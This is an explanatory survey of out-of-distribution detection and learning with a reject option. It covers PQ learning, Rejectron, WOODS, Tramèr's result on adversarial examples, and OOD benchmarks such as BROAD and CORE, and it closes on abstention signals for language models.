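The main version of the theory assumes two labels and an unknown rule f that assigns the correct label to every input under both P and Q. The rule belongs to a known class C with finite VC dimension d. These assumptions allow covariate shift of any severity. They don't allow an airplane submitted to a cat-dog classifier, because neither label would be correct, but they would if the labels were "dog" and "not a dog".

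Suppose a sensor reading indicates a fault if it lies in one unknown interval, and none of the 1,000 training readings did. The fault interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training readings, or beyond the largest or smallest one. The learner cannot tell which from the training readings alone, the same difficulty as in Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility proof. But it can use 1,000 unlabelled deployment readings to find out which gaps deployment readings tend to fall in.

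The learner rejects every gap with more than 30 deployment readings and predicts "no fault" everywhere else. It can make mistakes only in the one gap that contains the fault interval, so it mislabels at most 30 readings, or 3%. At most 32 gaps can contain more than 30 readings. An average gap holds about 0.1% of ID readings, so rejecting 32 average gaps gives a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Lowering the limit to 10 readings would cut the maximum error to 1%, but the learner might then have to reject 90 gaps, or about 9% of ID readings.

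### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to any class of finite VC dimension with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train h on the labelled examples. Because the true rule is in C, h can fit them without error.
2. Search C for another rule c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted deployment inputs as possible.
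3. If c disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the deployment inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary training procedure. The designer builds an artificial dataset in which each training example keeps its label and appears n + 1 times, where n is the number of deployment inputs. Each deployment input still accepted appears once, with the opposite of h's label. Misclassifying one training example then adds more errors than disagreeing with h on all the deployment inputs could remove. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

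The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule f agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always a candidate for c. If h mislabelled more than a share ε of the accepted deployment inputs, f would disagree with h on enough of them to keep the algorithm running. The false alarm rate stays low because Rejectron never rejects a training example, and a set that contains all of a large sample from P probably contains most of P.

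With n examples from each distribution, the false alarm rate is at most ε\* and the error rate on Q at most 2ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

For a simple class with VC dimension d = 10, and with δ = 0.05, 100,000 examples of each kind guarantee only that false alarms stay below about 10% and errors below about 20%. With ten million of each, these limits fall to 1.2% and 2.3%. Neural networks usually have a far higher VC dimension, so the bound is of little use for them at realistic sample sizes.

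Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for some classes and distributions, the two rates must add up to at least a constant times √(d/n) on average, however many unlabelled inputs the learner has. Halving this limit therefore takes four times as many labelled examples. In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, errors can fall roughly in proportion to d/n, so twice as many would be enough.

The guarantee also weakens if C contains no perfect rule, because the stopping argument relies on f being a candidate. If the best available rule may err on a share η of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee both rates below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%.

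### Why it may reject nearly everything

PQ learning limits false alarms under P but not rejections under Q. If Q is far from P, labels from P may provide no information about the right answers, and the learner can avoid errors only by rejecting. The available limit is

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + distance between P and Q,

where the distance (total variation) is the smallest share of inputs one would have to replace to turn P into Q. If the two distributions never produce the same input, the distance is 1 and the limit is useless. Inputs that are common to both have more protection. If the false alarm rate is 1%, the learner rejects at most 5% of Q through inputs that are no more than five times as likely under Q as under P.

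The learner could therefore reject every image from the hospital's new scanner, which would raise the total loss without violating the guarantee on errors. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) includes a fixed cost for each rejection in the total loss. Its bound on that loss exceeds the usual one by at most the rejection cost times the distance between P and Q. If a rejection costs 0.3 and the distance is 0.1, the extra term is 0.03 per input.

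Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when the training data leave out a group of people, because rejecting that group more often can itself be harmful. They recommend collecting more representative data instead.

### Repeated mistakes

Deployment data are especially useful against an adversary who finds one mistake and repeats it, because thousands of near-copies stand out even though each may look ordinary. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version of their guarantee for an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, and can replace any of the deployment inputs. The learner can still limit the number of errors because it chooses what to reject after receiving the altered batch.

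They tested this with eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, the simulated adversary took one misclassified example and made 3,000 copies, each with a slight change to one pixel. These copies made up half of the test inputs. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from P alone when to abstain, mislabelled 77% of the inputs it accepted. When the other half consisted of capital letters instead, its error rate was 0.8%, and it rejected almost only capitals.

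A basic version of their own method trained a classifier to separate P from Q and rejected the inputs that clearly belonged to Q. With a suitable threshold, it had few false alarms and few errors in both tests. The method does not protect an operator who has to answer immediately, because the first copies arrive before there is a batch to examine. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that rejection can still help in hindsight, for example if an online platform runs a daily check and removes the offensive images it finds.

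Rejectron, the algorithm from *Beyond Perturbations*, was also the main motivation for *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), which introduces a test specifically for shifts that damage a classifier's predictions.

### How much computation PQ learning takes

Rejectron assumes that, for any dataset, the designer can find the rule in C that makes the fewest errors. This problem is NP-hard for some very simple classes, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) connects PQ learning to reliable learning, where a learner may decline to answer but must rarely be wrong when it answers. Later work describes the two problems as computationally equivalent.

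So PQ learning is hard even for conjunctions, which are rules such as "fever and cough and no rash". An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions could also efficiently learn any DNF formula, which is a rule made by joining conjunctions with "or". Whether any algorithm can do that is a long-standing open problem.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced an apparently easier task, TDS learning. A TDS learner either rejects the whole deployment batch or returns a classifier with few errors on it, and it must accept if P and Q are the same. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary through the origin (homogeneous halfspaces), if the training distribution has a known, regular shape. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster algorithms for combinations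 of such rules when the training inputs are Gaussian. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the efficient results for halfspaces to PQ learning, also with Gaussian training inputs.

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient method for rejecting whole batches gives an efficient method for choosing which inputs to reject, and vice versa, even though rejecting a whole batch seems easier.

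Suppose a TDS learner rejects a batch of 100 deployment inputs with probability 0.90 but rejects 100 training inputs with probability only 0.05. Replacing the deployment inputs with training inputs one at a time must lower the probability by 0.85 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.0085 or more. At that position in the batch, the learner's decision contains a little information about where a single input came from. Klivans and colleagues combine many weak signals of this kind to divide the input space into regions:

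- where deployment inputs are far more common than training inputs, the system rejects
- where the TDS learner accepts, the system uses the classifier it returns
- where deployment inputs are very rare, any label will do, because mistakes there hardly matter

The equivalence also means that the hardness results for PQ learning apply to TDS learning. One way around them is to assume a known training distribution. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, do this for DNF formulas, assuming that the d binary inputs in training are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For a formula of size s, their PQ learner's running time is d raised to a power that grows as (log s)², compared with roughly √s for the best earlier method.

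The method first trains a classifier. It then searches for a polynomial whose average, among inputs with the same predicted label, is much larger in deployment than in training. It rejects the region where the polynomial is largest and repeats the search. Each step rejects many more deployment inputs than training inputs, so the false alarm rate stays low. Photographs do not follow a known distribution of this kind, so the speed guarantee does not apply to the cat-dog classifier.

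Klivans and colleagues found another way around the hardness results for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses. The learner can then estimate the boundary so precisely that it could be wrong only about nearby inputs, which it rejects. To avoid rejecting too many training inputs, it rescales the remaining ones and repeats the process. Because the learner makes its requests before it receives any deployment inputs, extra labels can replace advance knowledge of Q for this simple class.

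### Learning from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Many designers want to detect inputs from new classes, which PQ learning cannot label correctly. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) introduces a method for this problem called WOODS. It uses labelled ID data and unlabelled "wild" data from deployment, which is a mixture of ID inputs and outliers. WOODS trains a detector to reject as much of the wild data as possible while keeping both the false alarm rate on ID data and the classification loss below set limits.

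A fixed false alarm rate makes the unlabelled data informative. If a share p of the wild inputs are outliers, a detector with false alarm rate f and detection rate d rejects a share

(1 − p) · f + p · d

of the wild inputs. With p and f fixed, rejecting more of the mixture means detecting more outliers. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0, 1) and 10% of the wild inputs come from N(−2, 1), which the designer does not know. The detectors below all have 5% false alarms.

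| Detector | Share of the mixture rejected |
|---|---|
| Reject above 1.645 | 4.5% |
| Reject within 0.063 of zero | 4.6% |
| Reject beyond 1.96 on either side | 9.7% |
| Reject below −1.645 | 10.9% |

The last detector, which rejects the most, is the best one for these outliers. This is not a coincidence. The density of the mixture divided by the ID density is

(1 − p) + p · (likelihood ratio),

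which rises and falls with the likelihood ratio. A model that learns to separate wild inputs from ID inputs therefore ranks inputs in the optimal order, although nobody has labelled a single outlier. This is why such a mixture can supply the ratio in the cost rule of Narasimhan and colleagues.

Choosing the threshold that minimizes total loss also requires p. The quotient above is never less than 1 − p, so if it falls to 0.9 for clear photographs of dogs, outliers make up at least 10% of the mixture. They make up exactly 10% only if no outlier looks like those photographs, which is another assumption about the outliers.

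The method also assumes that the familiar part of the mixture still follows the training distribution. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs, but the deployed app receives 90% dogs and no outliers. Dog photographs are then 1.8 times as common as in training, so the detector will learn to treat them as outliers. The 5% false alarm limit, which was set on the training distribution, restricts how many photographs are rejected, but most of those rejected will be ordinary dog photographs.

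There must also be enough outliers to learn from. If they make up 1% of traffic, 10,000 wild inputs contain only about 100. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which applies WOODS to a classifier of plant diseases, describes the ratio of ID inputs to outliers as an important factor in how well WOODS performs. The paper's wild data combine unlabelled plant photographs with images from ImageNet-O, a collection of outliers for ImageNet classifiers. The paper calls the assumptions of WOODS the most realistic of any method it compares, because the other methods that train on outliers need a clean set of them.

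Unlike auxiliary outliers, the outliers in wild data come from deployment itself, but they include only kinds that have already appeared. The operator therefore has to keep retraining the detector as new kinds appear.

### An adversary who needs only one input

A 1% error limit still allows 100 mistakes in a batch of 10,000, which may be enough for someone who wants to get one prohibited image past a filter. Such an adversary can study a fixed detector and then choose a single input, and the operator has no batch in which it would stand out.

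Researchers have mostly studied small alterations, such as changes to each pixel that a person would hardly notice. An altered image that makes a classifier fail is called an adversarial example. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a reject option helps only to a limited extent, although rejecting such an image may seem easier than labelling it correctly.

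Suppose a system labels a photograph of a dog correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either labels it "dog" or rejects it. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every version within ε/2:

1. If the system accepts the altered image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and use that label.

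The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within ε/2 of the altered image and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system must label it "dog". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is correct within ε/2, a designer can build a system that is safe within ε by rejecting an input whenever the classifier labels another image within ε/2 of it differently. If computation is unlimited, a reject option therefore exactly doubles the size of the alterations that a system can withstand.

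Here the designer knows exactly which inputs to expect, namely every image within ε of an ordinary one. Knowing the kind of input in advance therefore does not always make it easy to reject.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best one then available. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against alterations of size 2.9, with rejected alterations counted as successes. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that size. Most of the detectors had been tested only on a fixed set of altered images, not on ones adapted to the detector, and many later failed against adapted inputs.

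The theorem does not prove these claims false, because Step 2 searches an enormous number of images, and the implied classifier might exist but be impractical to run. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation of this kind to gain robustness, and that a shortage of data seems to be the greater obstacle. Results for systems with mathematically proven robustness fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one provably robust classifier reached 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and a provably robust detector reached 37% for changes up to twice as large.

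The proof needs a measure of distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, does not have this property. The theorem also does not apply to a photograph of an airplane, which is not a slightly altered image of a dog and has no correct label for the classifier to recover. A detector can be good at rejecting unaltered airplanes even if it cannot withstand an adversary who alters them to get them accepted.

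## How benchmarks supply knowledge of the outliers

Most designers choose a detector before they have any deployment data, so they rely on published comparisons. In the usual comparison, researchers train a classifier on one ID dataset, run each detector on new images from that dataset and on a few fixed OOD datasets, and report one AUROC for each OOD dataset. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the outliers might be house numbers, photographs of rooms, small ImageNet photographs and random noise.

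Researchers have reused some of these OOD datasets for years, so a detector can benefit from knowledge of the test outliers even if it never trains on them. Its AUROC is then a poor guide to how well it will detect outliers that nobody chose in advance.

### How the test outliers shape the detector

Benchmarks supply knowledge of the outliers most directly through tuning. Ahmed and Courville criticise both the original ODIN and the GAN-based method of Lee and co-workers for choosing settings separately for each OOD dataset, which a designer without samples of the outliers cannot do. Fixed default settings only partly avoid the problem. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) ran ODIN with its defaults, but they acknowledge that those values originally came from tuning on new classes.

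Selecting the best method can have a similar effect without any tuning. Suppose 20 detectors are equally good, with an average AUROC of 0.85 over all the outliers that matter, but their results on any one dataset vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The winner on a single dataset will have an AUROC of about 0.94 there, but should score about 0.85 on a new one. If the detectors are compared by their average AUROC over four datasets, the winner's average is still about 0.90. If researchers develop only the methods that beat earlier ones on the same datasets, they repeat this selection many times.

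The datasets may also be a poor test of what researchers want to measure. Ahmed and Courville point out that simple image statistics can distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from noise, house numbers or scenes, and report that trivial baselines do reasonably well on such tests. Two collections of photographs can also differ in how people gathered and selected the pictures. Tiny ImageNet, a common set of outliers for CIFAR-10 classifiers, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes. The usual test rewards a detector for rejecting these images, even though the classifier has a correct label for each.

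Outliers from a second dataset usually differ from the in-distribution images in both class and style. Hsu and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences in their experiment with DomainNet. The table shows AUROCs for detectors that used no outliers for tuning.

| Outliers | Largest softmax output | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.536 | 0.698 |
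| Sketches of known classes | 0.755 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 0.845 |
| Sketches of new classes | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.604 | 0.891 |
| Uniform noise | 0.547 | 0.756 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

Outliers that differ in both class and style are easier to detect than those that differ in only one. Generalized ODIN scores 0.891 on sketches of new classes but 0.698 on photographs of new classes, so a researcher who tested it only on the sketches might overestimate how well it detects new classes. Noise reverses the ranking of the four detectors. The Mahalanobis detector is the best on noise but barely better than chance on photographs of new classes, where the plain softmax score is the best.

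### Tuning on one kind of outlier and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets. The first supplies the ID images, the second outliers for choosing the detector's settings and threshold, and the third different outliers for testing it. For the cat-dog classifier, a designer might tune the detector on sofas and then test it on airplanes.

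They rotated seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise through these roles, which gave 308 combinations for each method. Every test contained equal numbers of ID images and outliers, so guessing would be right half the time. An ordinary binary classifier, trained to separate the ID images from the tuning outliers, was almost always right on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third dataset.

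The methods that could adapt most to the tuning outliers generally lost the most accuracy. Simple methods also had trouble with larger images. Comparing an image's pixels with those of its nearest training examples worked well on handwritten digits, but its accuracy approached chance on larger and more varied photographs. ODIN did best on those photographs, though its average accuracy was below 80%.

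These figures include the effect of choosing a threshold, which AUROC leaves out. Suppose a strangeness score follows N(0, 1) on ID images, N(6, 1) on the tuning outliers and N(2, 1) on the test outliers. The best threshold for the tuning outliers is 3. At that threshold, the detector catches only 16% of the test outliers, and its accuracy on an equal mixture of ID images and test outliers is 58%. A threshold of 1 would have raised that accuracy to 84%. The AUROC on the test outliers is 0.92 whichever threshold the designer uses.

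The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, and none of the detectors used features from large pretrained models, so the accuracies do not show what is possible today. Later benchmarks kept the rule that test outliers must play no part in tuning. The more recent comparisons described below mostly test detectors that need no outliers at all, instead of rotating through three datasets. These comparisons usually report AUROC or FPR@95, neither of which requires a threshold fitted to outliers.

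### BROAD and its five types of shift

Keeping the tuning outliers separate does not help if all the test outliers are of one kind. Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore built BROAD (Benchmarking Resilience Over Anomaly Diversity), which uses ImageNet as the ID dataset and has 12 OOD datasets of five types:

- New classes: plants, animals and objects outside the ImageNet classes.
- Adversarial images: ImageNet photographs with small alterations that two standard attacks designed to mislead a classifier.
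- Synthetic images: pictures of ImageNet classes from two image generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion.
- Corruptions: ImageNet photographs with severe blur, noise, snow or changes in brightness.
- Multiple labels: photographs that prominently show objects from at least two ImageNet classes.

The last type is unusual because every object belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, but choosing only one label may still be a serious mistake. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system for finding dangerous objects that receives a picture of a knife and a hat, labels it "hat" and treats it as safe. They took the test photographs for this type from another collection, so a detector might have responded to the change of collection rather than the number of objects. To check, they also tested photographs from the same collection that showed only one of the chosen classes,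 and all the detectors performed close to chance on those.

They compared 17 existing scores on two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives AUROCs for some of the scores on the vision transformer. DICE is another score based on the logits.

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
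| Energy | 0.955 | 0.597 | 0.659 | 0.838 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| DICE | 0.557 | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.612 | 0.720 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 | 0.738 |
| Ensemble (Ens-V) | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 | 0.844 |

The Mahalanobis score that averages all layers is the best existing score for adversarial images and corruptions. But on photographs with multiple labels, its AUROC is 0.261, much worse than chance, so in about 74% of pairs it rates the photograph with several objects as more familiar than an ordinary ImageNet photograph. A designer who chose this detector for its performance on blurred images would get one that is more likely to accept such a photograph than an ordinary one.

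A detector can work well on a type of shift for which nobody designed it. In tests by Guille-Escuret and colleagues with the ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.911 on corruptions and only 0.738 on new classes, although Liu and colleagues had introduced it with tests on new classes. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that existing methods reliably detect only the kinds of unexpected input they were designed for. Their results support only the weaker claim that a designer could not have predicted the results on the other four types of shift from the result on new classes.

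Not every image in BROAD should be rejected. The ResNet-50 still correctly labelled 68% of the images that an attack called PGD had altered to fool the vision transformer, compared with 74% of the originals. Rejecting all the altered images would therefore mostly discard correct answers. Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran a second test on the adversarial and corrupted images, in which the detector only had to separate misclassified images from correctly classified ordinary ones. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

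### Combining scores when the type of shift is unknown

The last row of the table shows their partial remedy, an ensemble that calculates several existing scores for each image. It uses a mixture of ten normal distributions, fitted to the scores of ID images that the classifier labels correctly, to estimate how common each combination of scores is. It rejects images whose combination is uncommon.

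Considering scores together can reveal an outlier even when every score looks normal by itself. Suppose two scores follow N(0, 1) on ID images and have a correlation of 0.9. If an image scores 1.5 and −1.5, neither score is unusual. But the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.45 on ID images, so this image's difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations from the average.

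Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose the scores without using outliers. They avoided scores that were highly correlated on ID images and preferred those that better detected the classifier's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They still assumed that outliers produce unusual combinations of the chosen scores.

With the vision transformer, a designer who knew the type of shift in advance and picked the best existing score for each type would reach an average AUROC of 0.858. The best single score reaches 0.776 and the ensemble 0.844, so the ensemble gains more than four-fifths of what that knowledge would be worth. With the ResNet-50, the corresponding figures are 0.755 with knowledge of the type, 0.719 for the best single score and 0.739 for the best ensemble, a little over half of the possible gain. (The paper gives a larger improvement for the ResNet-50, apparently because it compares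 the ensemble with a score that is not the best in its own results table.)

With the ResNet-50, the ensemble's AUROC on inputs with multiple labels is only 0.608, compared with 0.675 for the softmax score. The full version can take up to 14 times as much computation as the classifier alone, but a faster version adds only 19–25% and still averages 0.827 on the vision transformer. The attacks in BROAD targeted the classifiers, so the results do not show how well the ensemble would withstand attacks aimed at the ensemble itself.

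### The task determines which outliers matter

Adding more types of shift makes a benchmark broader, but not necessarily more relevant. Ahmed and Courville argue that the inputs a detector should reject depend on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is abnormal for a system that classifies scenes. But a system that recognises objects should still recognise the bed, so a detector that rejects the picture because of the unusual surroundings makes that system worse.

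They would therefore leave changes in cameras or image compression out of the test, because a good classifier should cope with them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues reply that making a classifier robust is sometimes harder than having it give a warning, and that some users want to find synthetic images even when the classifier labels them correctly. The cost rule can support either position, depending on how well the classifier copes with the change.

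For object recognition, Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out classes from the designer's own data. With ten classes, the designer trains ten classifiers, leaves a different class out of each, and tests whether the detector rejects the missing class. All the images come from one collection, so the detector gains little from differences in style. Repeating the test for every class also makes it less likely that one lucky choice of outliers decides the result. For finer distinctions, they propose groups of related ImageNet classes:

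| Group | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 |
| Cars | 10 |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 |
| Spiders | 6 |
| Fungi | 6 |

They also prefer average precision to AUROC, because outliers are rare in the applications they have in mind.

This test requires no samples of future outliers, so any designer with several labelled classes can run it before deployment. But it assumes that new classes will resemble the known ones about as much as the known ones resemble each other. For example, a detector trained on five kinds of spider may reject a sixth kind but still accept a photograph of a sofa.

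### OpenOOD and the choice of classifier

OpenOOD, first released in 2022, provides common software and datasets for comparing detectors under the same conditions. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that OpenOOD's nine benchmarks include both near and far outliers, and that the best methods for CIFAR-10 were not the best for CIFAR-100. A 2023 version added more detectors, larger datasets and recent pretrained models. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the software for BROAD but objected that OpenOOD tested only one type of shift, which could favour overspecialised methods.

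OpenMIBOOD applies a similar approach to medical images, with 24 detectors and 14 datasets covering tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans. According to Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, methods that work on ordinary photographs often failed on these images, and scores based on features usually did better than those based on the classifier's probabilities.

Their own experiments varied the classifier as well as the outliers, comparing convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNets) trained from scratch with a fine-tuned vision transformer. They excluded ID images that the classifier had misclassified from the OOD test, so a score gained nothing by flagging them. Xia and Bouganis had traced much of the energy score's apparent advantage on one dataset to such images.

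Scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at finding ordinary mistakes, both for the convolutional networks and for the vision transformer. For stronger shifts, the best scores for the convolutional networks included NNGuide, which combines energy with similarity to nearby training examples. With the vision transformer, GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, was among the methods that remained competitive throughout. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned largely determine how well detection works.

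A more accurate classifier is not always better for detection. Shafaei and colleagues found that several detectors worked better with an older type of network than with a ResNet, although the ResNet classified images more accurately. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, 2026) reports almost no overall correlation (−0.04) between ImageNet accuracy and FPR@95, but FPR@95 first falls as accuracy rises and then increases again. This is broadly consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that detection improved with accuracy only until accuracy reached about 75%.

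The size of the dataset also affects which methods work well. Han (2024) reports that outlier exposure, the best method on standard benchmarks, struggled in a new large-scale test, while scores that respond to the magnitude of a network's features were consistently promising. Guille-Escuret and colleagues warn that such scores may be weak against adversarial images, which may produce unusually large features, while images of new classes tend to produce small ones.

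### Rankings that change with the rejection rate

Even when the outliers and the classifier are fixed, the best detector can depend on how many inputs the operator is willing to reject. *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on internet traffic, using two classifiers that received only the size and direction of 100 packets from each connection. One classifier separated malware from harmless traffic, and the other identified eight applications. The unknown inputs came from malware and applications in other datasets.

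The table gives the share of unknown traffic that ODIN and GradBP each detected. GradBP rejects an input if training on it would produce a large gradient near the end of the network.

| Share of all traffic rejected | Malware task, ODIN | Malware task, GradBP | Application task, ODIN | Application task, GradBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| 30% | 66% | 82% | 70% | 59% |
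| 50% | 75% | 98% | 92% | 84% |

At a rejection rate of 10%, GradBP and ODIN perform almost equally well. At higher rates, GradBP is clearly better on the malware task and ODIN on the application task. However, higher rates also reject a lot of ordinary traffic. In the malware task, GradBP rejects 33% of it to detect 98% of the unknown traffic.

The rejection rates also depend on how common outliers were in the test. The reported figures imply that unknown traffic made up about a quarter of the inputs in the malware task and a fifth in the application task. If only 1% of traffic were unknown, a detector that rejected 30 of every 100 connections would be rejecting at least 29 ordinary ones. An operator who expects few unknown inputs should therefore compare detectors at the same false alarm rate, not at the rejection rates in the table.

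Meiri and colleagues also tested a classifier with an extra class for unknown traffic. They trained this class on traffic from the same datasets that supplied the test unknowns, an advantage a designer would seldom have. In the malware task, the classifier detected 86% of the unknown traffic with 2% false alarms, while GradBP needed 12% false alarms to detect 82%. In the application task, it detected 54%, also with 2% false alarms, while ODIN detected only 21% with 7% false alarms when it rejected 10% of the traffic. Samples of the outliers therefore helped greatly in both tasks, but the detector still missed nearly half of the unknown applications.

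### Whether any detector leads on every type of shift

No detector in these comparisons is the best on every type of shift. Tajwar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 for 16 pairs of datasets. In BROAD, every existing score did poorly on at least one of the five types. The ensemble has the best average but is not the best on every type.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) is one of the more successful recent attempts at consistency. Yang, Kim and Bahk observe that a designer who does not know which outliers will arrive has no principled way to choose among existing scores. Their method splits an image's features into the component along the direction that the classifier uses for its predicted class and the remainder.

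Suppose each image has two features and the dog logit equals the first. A dog photograph with features (5, 2) and an airplane photograph with features (5, −2) then have the same dog logit. If the second feature, which doesn't affect the dog logit, is usually positive for dogs, it points in the usual direction for the dog photograph and in the opposite direction for the airplane photograph. CORE measures how well the part of the features that doesn't affect the predicted class's logit agrees with the usual direction for that class, puts this measure on the same scale as the energy score and adds the two.

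Yang, Kim and Bahk compared CORE with 16 other scores in five combinations of classifier and ID dataset. The table gives average AUROCs for some of them. The ResNet-18 column uses CIFAR-100 as the ID data, and the others use ImageNet. ASH removes the weaker activations from the features before calculating the logits, MDS++ is a version of the Mahalanobis score, and ComboOOD combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances.

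| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| MDS++ | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

ASH does well on both ResNets but worse than chance on the vision transformer, although the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer had the same ID data and the same outliers. CORE has the highest average over the five settings and never falls below 0.80, but ComboOOD is clearly better in both settings that use CIFAR-100. ComboOOD also has a slightly lower average FPR@95 (58.7% against 59.2%), so which method is best overall depends on the measure.

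In the ImageNet tests, Yang, Kim and Bahk gave the detectors only about 1% of the training images for calibration. With all the training images, ComboOOD improved from 0.712 to 0.837 on the vision transformer, and CORE from 0.843 to 0.851. Part of CORE's advantage is therefore that it needs few ID images. CORE also has more difficulty with close outliers. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.774, below the plain energy score's 0.792.

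All of these tests use datasets meant to contain new classes, so they do not show how CORE would handle adversarial images, corrupted images or photographs with several known objects. Many of the scores in BROAD failed on those kinds of images.

Results for the same score can also differ greatly between benchmarks. On new classes with a vision transformer, GradNorm averaged 0.909 in BROAD but 0.518 in the CORE comparison. The eight datasets in the CORE comparison include all three behind the BROAD figure. The other five could explain the whole difference only if GradNorm averaged 0.28 on them, so the particular pretrained network or the implementation probably matters too. A designer who chooses a detector for its published AUROC should therefore repeat the test on the classifier they will deploy.

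## Abstention and unfamiliar prompts in language models

Anyone testing an image detector can check which classes its classifier was trained on. Similarly, when Li and colleagues tested the language model BART, the sentence pairs in its fine-tuning data defined what counted as in-distribution. A chatbot has no such boundary, because its developer first trains it on a vast body of text in which almost any topic may occur (pretraining). The developer then trains it on selected examples and feedback that shape its answers (post-training), and often discloses neither set of data. "Unlike the training data" is therefore hard to define and even harder to test.

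A prompt's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a language model should answer it. People often ask about birthdays, but a model may have no way of getting a little-known person's birthday right. A request for a bread recipe in the form of a sonnet may be new and still easy. Designers therefore ask whether the answer is likely to be wrong, in which case the model should abstain, and whether the safeguards cover that kind of request. For requests the safeguards don't cover, designers can add a separate detector that screens prompts and responses.

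### Signals that an answer may be wrong

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If a model gives "3 July" and "July 3rd" a probability of 0.4 each, both look doubtful, although the model has given that date a total probability of 0.8.

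Asking the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the answers avoids this problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, and the disagreement would have been a good reason to abstain. Agreement is less informative, because a model can repeat a mistake. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

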